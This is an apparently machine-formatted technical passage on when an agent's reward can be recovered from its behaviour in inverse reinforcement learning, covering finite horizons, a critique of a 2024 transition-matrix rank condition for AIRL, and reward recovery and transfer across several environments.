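r'(C) − r(C) = 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.

Adding (−1, 0.9, 0) to the rewards of A, B and C therefore changes no behaviour.

Over T decisions, the discounted total of the same change is

γ^T u(s_T) − u(s_0),

where s_T is the state that would follow the last decision. Over an infinite horizon the first term shrinks to zero. With a deadline it remains, and it depends on where the path ends. In this example s_T is A exactly when the last decision takes place in B. With seven decisions, the altered reward gives the agent an extra 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 for ending in B, so its behaviour gives the change away.

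To show that no other change can stay hidden, Cao and colleagues count how often each path visits each state. With seven decisions and γ = 1, four of the paths from A are:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A hidden change Δ must have the same total on every path. Comparing the top two rows gives Δ(B) = Δ(C). Comparing the top and bottom rows gives Δ(A) + Δ(B) = 2Δ(C), so Δ(A) = Δ(C) as well. The matrix of visits has rank 3, and only a constant change can stay hidden.

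Seven decisions are more than this example needs, because the matrix already has rank 3 with five, although not with four if there is no discounting. The bound of Kim and colleagues is even looser, at eleven decisions, because T₀ is 5 here and they count their horizon of 2T₀ in steps between decisions.

### Random transitions and terminal rewards

Kim and colleagues leave open when a problem with random transitions is weakly identifiable. Aperiodicity alone does not guarantee it. In the noisy checkerboard gridworld, the agent sometimes stays in place by accident, which makes the graph aperiodic, but its choices do not affect the probability of landing on a white cell at any future time. Adding the same number to the reward of every white cell therefore does not change the agent's behaviour, whatever the deadline.

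Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to tasks that end with a known terminal reward, which depends on the final state. They use two conditions. An environment has full access at horizon T if, starting from its initial state, the agent can be in any state when it makes its last decision. It has full action rank if the matrix of visits has rank |S|. With random transitions, each row of this matrix gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state under one plan of action.

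By their Theorem 3, recovery is impossible unless the environment has full access at some horizon. If it has full access at horizon T, then by Theorem 4 the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment also has full action rank. The "only if" part requires that a plan can prescribe different actions in different states. Otherwise, an action with opposite effects in two states could seem to have no effect on average.

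The proof starts at the end of the task. With terminal reward g, the last decision gives

r(s,a) = v(s) + log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γE[g(s')|s,a],

where v(s) is the unknown value of state s at that time. Working backwards from there gives one linear equation in v for each plan. The known terminal reward changes only the constants in these equations, so the rank needed is the same with or without it.

For deterministic transitions, Corollary 1 turns this into a bound on the horizon. Let d be the largest number of steps needed to reach any state from the start. If the agent can stay in its starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough. If it can return to the start by two cycles of coprime lengths R and R', d + RR' decisions are enough. In the three-state example, this bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. In the ring where the agent can stay in A, three decisions are enough if it starts there.

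Corollary 2 gives the same bounds for random transitions if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states, as in Corollary 4. The gridworld with slippery floors meets this requirement, but the noisy checkerboard does not.

Checking full action rank by listing plans quickly becomes impractical. Even if each plan only fixes a sequence of actions, four actions and fifteen decisions give more than a billion plans. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the list by treating the reward and the value function at each time as unknowns in one linear system. The observer can recover the reward if and only if the system determines it up to a constant shift. For a five-by-five gridworld with four actions and fifteen decisions, the system has 1,500 equations and 475 unknowns.

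They found that the rewards in this gridworld can be recovered from any starting cell, even though 10% of moves go in an unintended direction. Recovery fails when they remove all transitions from a cell to itself, because every move then switches between the two colors of a checkerboard. It also fails when the agent starts in a strip of cells that it can leave but not re-enter. The rewards inside the strip then remain undetermined. In a similar grid with a one-way column, they restored recovery by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks.

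### What the deadline costs

The results above require the observer to know the terminal reward. If it is unknown, the extra information disappears. In the three-state example, an agent with the altered reward gains γ^T for finishing with a move to A, but a terminal reward that is lower by 1 in A cancels this gain. The terminal reward can be adjusted in the same way for any solution u of the invariance equation, so decomposability becomes necessary again for state-only rewards.

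The agent must know the deadline too. If a task has the same chance of ending after every step, the expected time remaining is always the same, so the agent's policy does not change over time. The chance of ending then has the same effect as discounting in a task without end.

This limits the advice that Kim and colleagues give to a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value in a maze. They recommend letting the mouse stay still, which makes the maze aperiodic, but the theorem applies only if the mouse also knows when the trial will end and plans for it. If the mouse can stay still everywhere, the maze already meets the decomposability condition, so the neuroscientist can recover a state-only reward even without a deadline.

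The observer must also estimate a separate policy for each time step. Cao and colleagues note that this takes many short runs, whereas a single long run can be enough over an infinite horizon. AIRL as described by Fu and colleagues learns one policy that doesn't depend on the time step, so it averages out the changes over time that provide the extra information. Adding the time step to the state would let the policy change over time, but it would also let the reward do so unless the designer prevents this.

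Recovering a constant reward depends on estimating the policy at each time, which can take a lot of data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies a harder problem that also depends on these estimates. It allows the reward to switch a few times during a task and looks for the explanation with the fewest switches. In one experiment, an agent made 50 decisions per run in a five-by-five gridworld, and its reward switched five times. The method found 1.1 switches on average with 200,000 runs and 3.5 with a million. It needed 8 million runs to find all five switches for each of ten test rewards.

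Most of those estimates may say little about the ambiguity that the deadline is supposed to resolve. Return to the three states with γ = 0.9, give every state two buttons, and let the buttons differ only in A. An agent whose reward is 0 everywhere goes from A to B half the time, whatever the clock shows. With the altered reward (−1, 0.9, 0), its choice in A depends on how many decisions are left, including the present one:

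| Decisions left | Probability of going from A to B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 12 | 50.2% |
| 20 | 50.006% |

With two decisions left, the agent favours B because it will then finish there. With three left it favours C, from which it must move to B just in time for the last decision. Further from the end, both routes give it similar chances of finishing in B, and discounting reduces the value of finishing there. An observer would need to see tens of millions of choices made with 20 decisions left to detect the difference.

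For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a matrix that describes how strongly behaviour responds to small changes in the weights. Its kernel contains exactly the changes that behaviour can't reveal. The matrix is a sum over time steps, so it can be used to measure how much information each step contributes. By this measure, in the three-state example with a long horizon and a true reward of 0, about 97% of the information about the false reward comes from choices made with two, three or four decisions left.

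## 2024: replacing the condition with the rank of a transition matrix

A known deadline gives the observer more data, so the reward can be recovered under a weaker condition. Two papers from 2024 tried to replace the decomposability condition for tasks that never end, where the observer doesn't get this extra data. In a March study of AIRL, Zhang and colleagues proposed a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. A follow-up in October calls the decomposability condition "overly idealized" and presents the rank condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring a reward. It also uses random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always meet the rank condition.

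If this were right, AIRL users would seldom need to worry about which environment their demonstrations came from. But the new condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for recovering the reward. Both papers also advise on which learning algorithm to use inside AIRL, and separate evidence supports that advice.

### From the invariance equation to a rank

Zhang and colleagues start from the invariance equation,

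r'(s) − r(s) = γE[u(s')|s,a] − u(s) for every action a,

and average it over the actions, weighting each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. Only the expectation depends on the action, so only that term changes. Let

P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s'|s,a)

be the probability that the demonstrator goes from s to s' in one step. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random without anyone choosing. The average of the invariance equation is then

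r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ P(s'|s) u(s') − u(s),

where the sum runs over the next states s'. There is now one equation per state, and together they form the matrix equation

(γP − I)X = b.

I is the identity matrix, X lists the values u(s), and b lists the reward differences r'(s) − r(s).

If γP − I has rank |S| − 1, the equation (γP − I)X = 0 has one free variable. As γ approaches 1, the requirement becomes rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, and the solution approaches a vector whose entries are all equal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that u is constant, so b is too, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. They add that the rank of P − I cannot exceed |S| − 1, because every row of P sums to 1, so one only needs to rule out a lower rank.

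Two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same policy exactly when their Q functions differ by a function of the state. The 2024 paper states this condition for an agent that maximises reward alone, which is incorrect. An ordinary optimal policy can also fit rewards whose Q functions differ by more than a function of the state, as it does in the two-room building. The argument below therefore assumes a soft-optimal agent, for which the invariance equation is correct.

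### What the rank measures

The rank of P − I is |S| − 1 exactly when the only functions u that satisfy Pu = u are constant. The equation Pu = u means that the value of u at each state equals its expected value one step later. Whether it has non-constant solutions depends on where the chain ends up. Every finite chain eventually enters a recurrent class, which is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can get from any state to any other.

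A solution of Pu = u must be constant on each recurrent class. At a state where u is highest within the class, u equals its average over the next states, so all of those states must have the same value. Repeating this argument for their successors eventually covers the whole class. Outside the recurrent classes, u is an average of the class values, weighted by the probability of ending up in each class. The solutions therefore have one free number per recurrent class, and the rank condition holds exactly when there is only one recurrent class.

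A soft-optimal demonstrator tries every action, so the averaged chain includes every transition that the environment allows. If the agent can get from any state to any other, all the states form a single recurrent class and the condition holds. The corridor building therefore satisfies the condition, although its reward can't be recovered.

With an ordinary optimal agent, whether the condition holds can also depend on the demonstrator. In the two-room building, an agent that prefers B ends up there from either room, so there is one recurrent class. An agent with a constant reward might stay wherever it starts, in which case each room is a recurrent class and the building fails the condition.

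In the May 2024 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues remark that one can't test the rank when the dynamics are unknown. This is a little too pessimistic for finite environments. The number of recurrent classes depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities, and standard graph algorithms can count the classes in time proportional to the number of moves. As with linked states, samples can confirm the condition but not refute it, because a newly observed move between known states may merge two recurrent classes but cannot create a new one.

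### What goes wrong in the averaged equation

For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I has rank |S|, not |S| − 1 as the argument assumes. If γPu = u, then each entry of u is γ times an average of u's entries. That average can't exceed the largest entry in absolute value, and γ is below 1, so u must be zero and the matrix is invertible. The assumption is therefore false for every discount factor that the theorem about AIRL allows. Setting γ to 1 doesn't fix the argument, because the value functions that define u may then be infinite.

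Since the matrix is invertible, every b has exactly one matching u, so the averaged equation doesn't rule out any reward. In the two-room building with γ = 0.9, the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent heads for B 71% of the time. For a second reward of 0 in A and 2 in B, the averaged equation has the solution u(A) ≈ −6.4 and u(B) ≈ −7.4. But an agent with this second reward would behave differently, heading for B 86% of the time.

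The original invariance equation excludes this second reward. In room A, its right-hand side is about 0.64 for "stay" and −0.26 for "move", when both should equal the reward difference of 0. The two errors cancel when averaged with weights of 29% and 71%. The observer identifies u by comparing actions, as in the kernel condition, and averaging removes these comparisons. It leaves one equation per state, which gives the change in reward once u is known but does not restrict u.

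Zhang and colleagues get a constant u only by solving the equation with b set to zero. Since b is the difference between the learned reward and the true one, this assumes that the two are equal, when the observer is trying to find out how much they differ.

Without that assumption, a high rank does not help. At γ = 1, the rank of P − I is the dimension of the space of reward changes b for which the averaged equation has a solution. The proposed condition therefore holds when the averaged equation allows as many false rewards as possible.

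The two-state cycle shows this in the smallest possible case. Its matrix is

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Row of P − I for A | −1 | 1 |
| Row of P − I for B | 1 | −1 |

The second row is minus the first, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1, and the cycle passes. But its reward is not identified, since the false change found earlier, −1 in A and γ in B, leaves behaviour the same. This is true for every γ below 1, so letting γ approach 1 doesn't identify the reward either. In the limit the false change is (−1, 1), and its multiples are exactly the changes for which the averaged equation can still be solved at γ = 1.

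A ring of 900 states where the only action moves the agent to the next state also passes, although the behaviour of an agent with only one action reveals nothing about the rewards.

### Whether the agent or chance picks the next state

Zhang and colleagues support their condition with an example of their own, which meets the decomposability condition but fails the rank condition. It has three states, here called A, B and C, and the averaged chain moves between them with these probabilities:

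| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three states are linked, because B can reach each of them in one step. The chain has two recurrent classes, {A} and {C}, so P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL can't extract a disentangled reward here.

Whether they are right depends on whether the probabilities in the row for B come from the environment or from the agent's own choices, which the matrix doesn't show.

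Suppose they come from the environment, and the agent has only one action. Then any function u satisfies the invariance equation. For example, u(A) = 0, u(B) = ½ and u(C) = 1 with γ = 0.9 gives a false reward that is unchanged in A, 0.05 lower in B and 0.1 lower in C. The reward is unrecoverable, but not because the rank is low, since the one-button ring has the highest possible rank and the agent's behaviour there reveals just as little about the reward.

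Now suppose that the agent has three buttons in every state. In A and C they all keep it where it is, and in B they lead with certainty to A, B and C. Transitions are deterministic and all states are linked, so the observer can recover the reward. Try the same u as before. In state B, the right-hand side of the invariance equation is

- 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the button that leads to A,
- 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 for the button that leads back to B,
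- 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the button that leads to C.

The average is −0.05, so u still satisfies the averaged equation. But the invariance equation requires the same number for all three buttons, which only a constant u gives. An observer who sees the agent press each button in B a third of the time can infer that the reward is the same in all three states.

Recovery also works when the rewards differ. Let the reward be 0.1 in C and 0 in A and B; P − I still has rank 1. In B, the agent goes to A 19.8% of the time, stays 31.6% of the time and goes to C 48.6% of the time. The log-odds of C against A are 0.9, so C's value is 0.9/γ = 1 higher than A's. Once the agent enters A or C, it stays there forever, so the difference in reward is (1 − γ) × 1 = 0.1, which matches the true rewards.

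Neither condition implies the other, and an environment can meet both without revealing the reward:

| Environment | All states linked | Rank condition holds | Reward recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-state cycle | no | yes | no |
| Corridor building | no | yes | no |
| Three states, agent picks | yes | no | yes |
| Three states, chance picks | yes | no | no |
| Ten buttons, each leading to a uniformly random state | yes | yes | no |

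The rank condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering a state-only reward. The October paper goes further than the March one and states that the decomposability condition "transforms into" the rank condition in its formulation. The March paper's three-state example contradicts this because it meets only one of the two conditions.

### Large random matrices

Because the dynamics are unknown, the October paper treats P as random. It assumes each row comes from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all lists of |S| probabilities that sum to 1 equally likely. Drawing |S| independent exponential numbers with mean 1 and dividing each by their total produces such a row.

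The theorem concerns the singular values of P − I as the number of states, |S|, goes to infinity. One of them is always 0. With high probability, the other |S| − 1 all lie within |S|^(−1/4) of 1, a margin of about 0.18 for 900 states and 0.14 for 2,500. These |S| − 1 values are then all nonzero, so P − I has rank |S| − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed the same pattern.

A shorter argument also explains why the singular values behave like this. Entries of P are typically around 1/|S|, so P is close to the matrix whose entries are all 1/|S|. Subtracting I from that matrix gives a matrix with one singular value of 0 and the rest equal to 1. The random difference between P and the uniform matrix has a largest singular value of about 2/√|S|, so the singular values of P − I are within about 2/√|S| of those values. For 900 states this margin is about 0.07, which is tighter than the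 theorem's.

The rank follows directly from the assumption that P has a flat Dirichlet distribution. Under this assumption, every entry of P is positive with probability one, so the chain can jump from any state to any other. It therefore has one recurrent class, and the rank is |S| − 1. This argument works even with three states and doesn't require random matrix theory.

The assumption is also strange for these environments, because it describes a world where the next state hardly depends on the current one. In a maze, the agent can only move to a neighbouring cell, so with 900 cells and five possible destinations from each, at least 895 of the 900 entries in every row are zero.

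In a 30-by-30 checkerboard gridworld whose opposite edges join up, with an agent that makes its four moves equally often, the non-zero singular values of P − I range from about 0.011 to 2, so they are far from all being 1. The largest singular value, 2, belongs to the function that is +1 on white cells and −1 on black cells. Every move changes the colour, so the average of this function one step later is the negative of its current value, and applying P − I multiplies it by −2. This is the same pattern that hides a false reward on a checkerboard, so the gridworld's reward is unrecoverable even though the gridworld passes the rank test.

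The October paper extends the theorem to environments with obstacles. It sets a fixed fraction of the entries in a row to zero, to represent places the agent can't reach from that row's state, and draws the rest as before. The number of such rows can grow only as a small power of |S|, whereas a maze has zeros in every row. In simulations based on the two-dimensional maze, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider. The paper explains that wide barriers affect too many rows for the theorem to apply, and leaves this case to future work.

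Even a realistic distribution over P would not be enough, because P doesn't show how the actions differ. If we drew a separate random matrix for each of two or more actions, the kernel condition would hold with probability one and the reward would be recoverable. But the same P could come from an agent with a single action. An observer who knew P exactly could not distinguish these cases, so a theorem about P's typical rank cannot be used to distinguish them either.

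### The transfer experiments

The October paper concludes that the environment almost never causes poor transfer, and attributes it instead to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. Both 2024 papers recommend learning the reward with PPO and then using SAC to train a policy on that reward in the new environment. This advice could be right even though the argument about the rank is wrong.

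PPO is an on-policy method, which means that it learns from behaviour its policy has just produced. SAC is off-policy, so it also reuses older data, and it adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested all four ways of assigning the two algorithms to the two stages. The demonstrator in each original environment was an agent trained with SAC:

| Reward learned in | Demonstrator's mean return | New environments |
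|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Right | −7.73 | PointMaze-Left, PointMaze-Multi |
| PointMaze-Double | −10.61 | PointMaze-Multi |
| Ant | 2,519.14 | disabled ant, ant with legs of twice the length |

PointMaze-Right and PointMaze-Left differ in which side of the wall the agent can get around. PointMaze-Multi has one more barrier than PointMaze-Double. In each new environment, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a million steps with five random seeds. They present the results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

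Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training SAC on the true reward in all five transfers. Using PPO for both stages worked well from PointMaze-Right to PointMaze-Left but performed worse in the harder transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly even with a different algorithm for the new policy.

The May revision adds checks on the best-performing combination. Zhang and colleagues took the reward from six points in the last million steps of training, and it transferred well from each, so the good transfers were not due to a lucky stopping point. They also varied the number of recorded steps in the demonstrations between 10,000 and a million, and again report robust results.

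These experiments do not test the rank condition, because Zhang and colleagues did not include an environment that violates it to check whether transfer fails there. The condition also applies to a finite number of states, while the mazes and the ant have continuous ones.

Zhang and colleagues see further evidence of disentangled rewards in PointMaze-Multi, where rewards learned in two different mazes performed about equally well. This is better evidence than a single successful transfer, but the point mass responds to forces the same way in all of these mazes. Both learned rewards could therefore contain a false reward that depends on the link between position and velocity, like the one found for the mass on a line, without it hurting performance in any maze.

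Unequal training lengths also weaken the comparison between the algorithms. In the March version, the reward was learned over 5 million steps in the mazes and 10 million in the ant task with PPO, but over only 1.5 million and 3 million with SAC. Zhang and colleagues chose these lengths so that imitation had converged but the reward had not begun to overfit. Still, PPO's discriminator had more than three times as many steps for training on behaviour unlike the demonstrator's, and this alone might produce a reward that works better for training from scratch.

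It is also unclear which reward the experiments transferred. Fu and colleagues transferred only the candidate reward g. The procedure printed in both versions of Zhang and colleagues' paper instead transfers log D − log(1 − D), the signal that trains AIRL's policy. At AIRL's optimum, this signal is zero on every transition that the discriminator has learned. If the experiments followed the printed procedure, better imitation would leave less reward to transfer, which would put SAC at a disadvantage because it imitates well. This objection does not apply if the experiments transferred g alone.

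### Two explanations for SAC's poor transfer

The March paper gives SAC's entropy bonus as the cause, but that explanation works only if the demonstrator maximises reward alone, and the demonstrators in these experiments were also trained with SAC. This objection might not fully apply, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with a standard deviation of only 0.01. If that figure refers to the actions, the demonstrations were nearly deterministic.

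The October paper offers a different explanation, based on the variance of SAC's updates. Off-policy methods can correct for old data by weighting each action by the ratio

ρ = π(a|s)/π_b(a|s),

where π is the current policy and π_b the one that produced the data. The ratio averages 1, and its variance grows as the two policies move apart. For instance, if the old policy pressed two buttons equally often and the current one presses them 71% and 29% of the time, the ratios are 1.42 and 0.58 and the variance is about 0.18. With on-policy data the ratio is always 1. The October paper argues that the extra variance makes SAC's training unstable and so spoils the reward.

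This account doesn't match how people normally run SAC, which updates its Q function for the action in the stored data and draws only the next action from the current policy, so it doesn't need the ratio. PPO does use such a ratio, because its policy changes between the several updates it makes from each batch of data. The paper's variance calculation also treats ρ as independent of the rest of the update, although both depend on the same action. Finally, updates unstable enough to ruin the reward would probably also hurt SAC's imitation, but SAC learned to imitate faster than PPO and reached higher returns.

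An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help decide between the two explanations. Its rewards should transfer well if entropy is the problem and badly if old data is. Zhang and colleagues tried one such algorithm, TD3, inside AIRL in PointMaze-Right. Its returns varied so much across ten seeds that they judged it unsuitable even for imitation, and they blamed vanishing gradients. The opposite combination, PPO with an entropy bonus matched to the demonstrator's, would avoid that difficulty.

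## 2022–2026: recovering or transferring rewards from several environments

If a reward may depend on the action and the task never ends, behaviour in one environment always leaves |S| numbers undetermined. Behaviour in a second environment can determine them. Suppose the electrician swaps the wires in the two-room building and the same agent keeps living there. An agent with the shaped reward would now mostly press "move" in room A, but the real agent mostly presses "stay", so the observer can reject the shaped reward.

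### Two environments, one reward

Take two environments with the same states and actions but different transitions, different discount factors, or both. Suppose that r and r' each explain the agent's soft-optimal behaviour in both. Each environment then has its own invariance equation, with its own difference in value functions, u₁ or u₂. The change in reward, r'(s,a) − r(s,a), is the same in both, so

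γ₁E₁[u₁(s')|s,a] − u₁(s) = γ₂E₂[u₂(s')|s,a] − u₂(s) for every state s and action a.

Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing" if this equation forces u₁ or u₂ to be constant. Their Theorem 2 states that if the pair is value-distinguishing and some reward explains both policies, the policies determine that reward up to a constant. This follows because a constant u₁ changes the reward only by a constant. The equation stands for |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns, so two actions give as many equations as unknowns.

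Rolland and colleagues turned the definition into a calculation for checking a given pair of environments. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁T₁ for the first environment next to I − γ₂T₂ for the second, then stack the results for all actions. By their Theorem 3, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

For the two rooms before and after the swap, with γ = 0.9, the matrix is

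| Room and button | u₁(A) | u₁(B) | u₂(A) | u₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, move | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two "stay" rows have the same sum as the two "move" rows, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the rank is at most 3. The first three rows are linearly independent, so the rank is exactly 3, which is 2|S| − 1. An observer who sees the agent before and after the swap can therefore recover all four entries of the reward table up to a constant.

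The redundant row can be used to check the model. Suppose the agent's only reward is a loss of 1 whenever it changes rooms. It presses "stay" 73% of the time before the swap and "move" 73% of the time after it. No reward table over rooms and buttons fits both policies, because this agent's reward depends on where it ends up. The theorem assumes that r(s,a) is the same in both environments, and a reward that depends on the next state usually breaks that assumption when the transitions change.

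A second environment doesn't always help. In the corridor building, both buttons in a room lead back to the corridor. Swapping the wires there leaves each room with two identical rows, so the matrix has at most four different rows and can't reach the rank of 5 that recovery requires.

### Two discount factors

The environments may also differ only in how patient the agent is. With the same transitions in both, the equation for the pair becomes

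u₁(s) − u₂(s) = E[γ₁u₁(s') − γ₂u₂(s')|s,a] for every action a.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂ must have the same expected next value under every action. If the environment meets the kernel condition, this function is a constant, and the equation makes u₁ − u₂ the same constant. If the discount factors differ, both differences can be constant only if u₁ and u₂ are constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that the kernel condition is also necessary here.

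In a deterministic environment, an observer therefore needs the decomposability condition to recover an action-dependent reward from a patient agent and an impatient one. Fu and colleagues needed the same condition to recover a state-only reward from one agent.

### Restricting the reward as well

Observers can use several environments and also restrict the class of rewards. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent lives first in the corridor building and then in one where A is the corridor between B and C. Neither building meets the decomposability condition, but an observer can learn from the first how much more the agent likes A than B, and from the second how much more it likes B than C. Together, these differences determine the reward up to a constant.

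Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues covers rewards that are weighted sums of d known, linearly independent features. It adds a column to the matrix for each feature, plus rows that require the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. If some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the observer needs rank 2|S| + d − 1 and recovers the reward up to a constant. If no weighted sum is, rank 2|S| + d determines the reward exactly, because adding a nonzero constant to a reward in this class gives a reward outside it.

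This made recovery possible in the investment model, where uncontrollable productivity had prevented it. The firm's true reward is a weighted sum of its output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with weights 1, 1 and −1. With 400 states and three features, the matrix had full rank, 803, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the weights. The result depends on having the right features, which an economist would have to take from theory.

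For three environments, the matrix without features gains another block of columns and the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

Their other tests used action-dependent rewards. In 100 pairs of randomly drawn environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. In the 10-by-10 gridworld, they added a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down and 10 for left. They recovered this reward up to a constant from two agents in grids with move failure rates of 20% and 40%, and also from two agents with different discount factors in the same grid. These tests used exact policies and transitions, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how the method performs on data.

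### When the transitions are estimates

The margin that protects the one-environment rank test from estimation errors is adapted from Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues, which covers two environments. With ε again limiting the error in each estimated transition matrix, the true pair passes the rank test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

ε√(2|A|) max(γ₁,γ₂).

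(The theorem calls this value an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values.)

The margin is stricter than it needs to be for patient agents. In the two-room example, the singular values are 2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The 0.2 comes from pairing a constant u₁ with a constant u₂ that doesn't match it. When both discount factors equal γ, such a pair keeps the second-smallest singular value at or below (1 − γ)√(2|A|). The theorem can therefore certify a pair of environments only if ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, however different the environments are. That limit is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Under Rolland and colleagues' sampling bound, the two-room example would need about 1,000 recorded presses of each button in each building at γ = 0.9, and about 100,000 at γ = 0.99.

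The mismatched constants are harmless, though. Estimated probabilities still sum to 1, so estimation errors never affect constant functions. Removing constants from the calculation would leave 1.8 as the relevant singular value in this example.

### Transfer without full recovery

Predicting an agent's behaviour in one new environment may not require recovering its whole reward. By Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues, two observed environments are enough exactly when every change to the reward that is undetectable in both is also undetectable in the new one, so watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about it. Equivalently, adding the new environment to the matrix must raise the matrix's rank by exactly |S|. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed policies but gives a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

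The investment model meets this condition even without the features. Rolland and colleagues observed firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and could then predict the behaviour of a firm with a standard deviation of 0.6. In a gridworld with wind from four directions, observing agents under four different wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other, although no number of agents would have determined the reward. They conjecture that four were enough because there are four wind directions, which is plausible because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination, possibly with negative weights, of four linearly independent ones.

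They also consider two discount factors in one environment, which allow prediction for every other discount factor if the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others. A "stay" action available in every state qualifies because its matrix is the identity.

To use Theorem 11, the observer must know the new environment's transitions in advance. Preparing for any transitions requires much more. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study agents that must also keep certain safety costs below given thresholds. They ask when all rewards that explain the behaviour in one environment lead to the same policy as one another, for all transitions close to the original ones and for all thresholds. By their Theorem 4.12, this happens only if the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.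 Any range of allowed changes, however small, includes two sets of transitions that together rule out every reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant. So a single environment is never enough for this guarantee if the reward can be any function of state and action.

Safety limits add a further ambiguity. Suppose an agent may choose the better of two actions at most 75% of the time. With a reward of 2 for that action and 0 for the other, the agent would choose the better action 88% of the time without the limit, so it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the better action's reward were 200.

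The 2023 paper also gives a rank test for restricted classes of rewards. If a class passes, its rewards can be recovered exactly from one environment. Any class that contains the constant rewards fails, but the observer can avoid this by fixing the reward of one state at zero. With deterministic transitions, no safety costs and state-only rewards that are arbitrary except at that state, the test then gives the same answer as the decomposability condition.

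### Why exact rank misleads

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that relying on this assumption can go badly wrong with a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, an agent earns 1 per step in state B and 0 in state A, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, both buttons lead to A with probability 0.75 from either state. In the second, both lead to A with probability 0.25, except that one button in A raises this probability by β.

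The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But suppose β is 0.01 and the observer recovers the reward with its sign reversed, so that B gives a reward of −1 per step. This reward fits the agent's behavior in the first environment perfectly, because the agent's choices there have no effect. In the second, the agent presses the special button in A 49.8% of the time under the true reward and would press it 50.2% of the time under the reversed one. The observer would need to see about 50,000 choices in A before this difference reached two standard errors.

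Now move the agent to a third environment where B is permanent and one button in A leads there. An agent with the true reward presses that button 79% of the time, and one with the reversed reward presses it 4% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, the mistake costs 4.81 out of a possible 16.2 in discounted reward plus entropy. (The paper's definition of the third environment seems to have a misprint, but its figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

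### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the undetectable changes to the reward form a linear subspace of dimension |S|. An observer with data from both environments can't detect a change that lies in both subspaces, and will have trouble detecting one that lies close to both.

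Principal angles measure this closeness. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the |S|-th. The first angle is zero here because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is greater than zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

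For the two rooms before and after the swap, the second angle is 84°, close to the maximum of 90°. In the example with β = 0.01, it is about 0.4°.

Their first guarantee, Theorem 3.10, concerns a reward under which both observed agents are within ε̂ of optimal. A policy trained on this reward is then within

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal for the true reward, whatever the new transitions are. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy term, the rewards and the environments. The theorem assumes that an agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under any policy. Between 84° and 0.4°, the angle alone makes the guarantee about 44,000 times weaker.

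Theorem 3.11 covers a reward learned in one environment and used in another. It bounds the loss by

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between two rewards in the class. The second term stays even with unlimited data. This fits their 2023 result: exact transfer to all nearby transitions is impossible, but the loss is small if the change is small. For the swapped wires, the largest angle is also 84°, so the theorem gives almost no protection.

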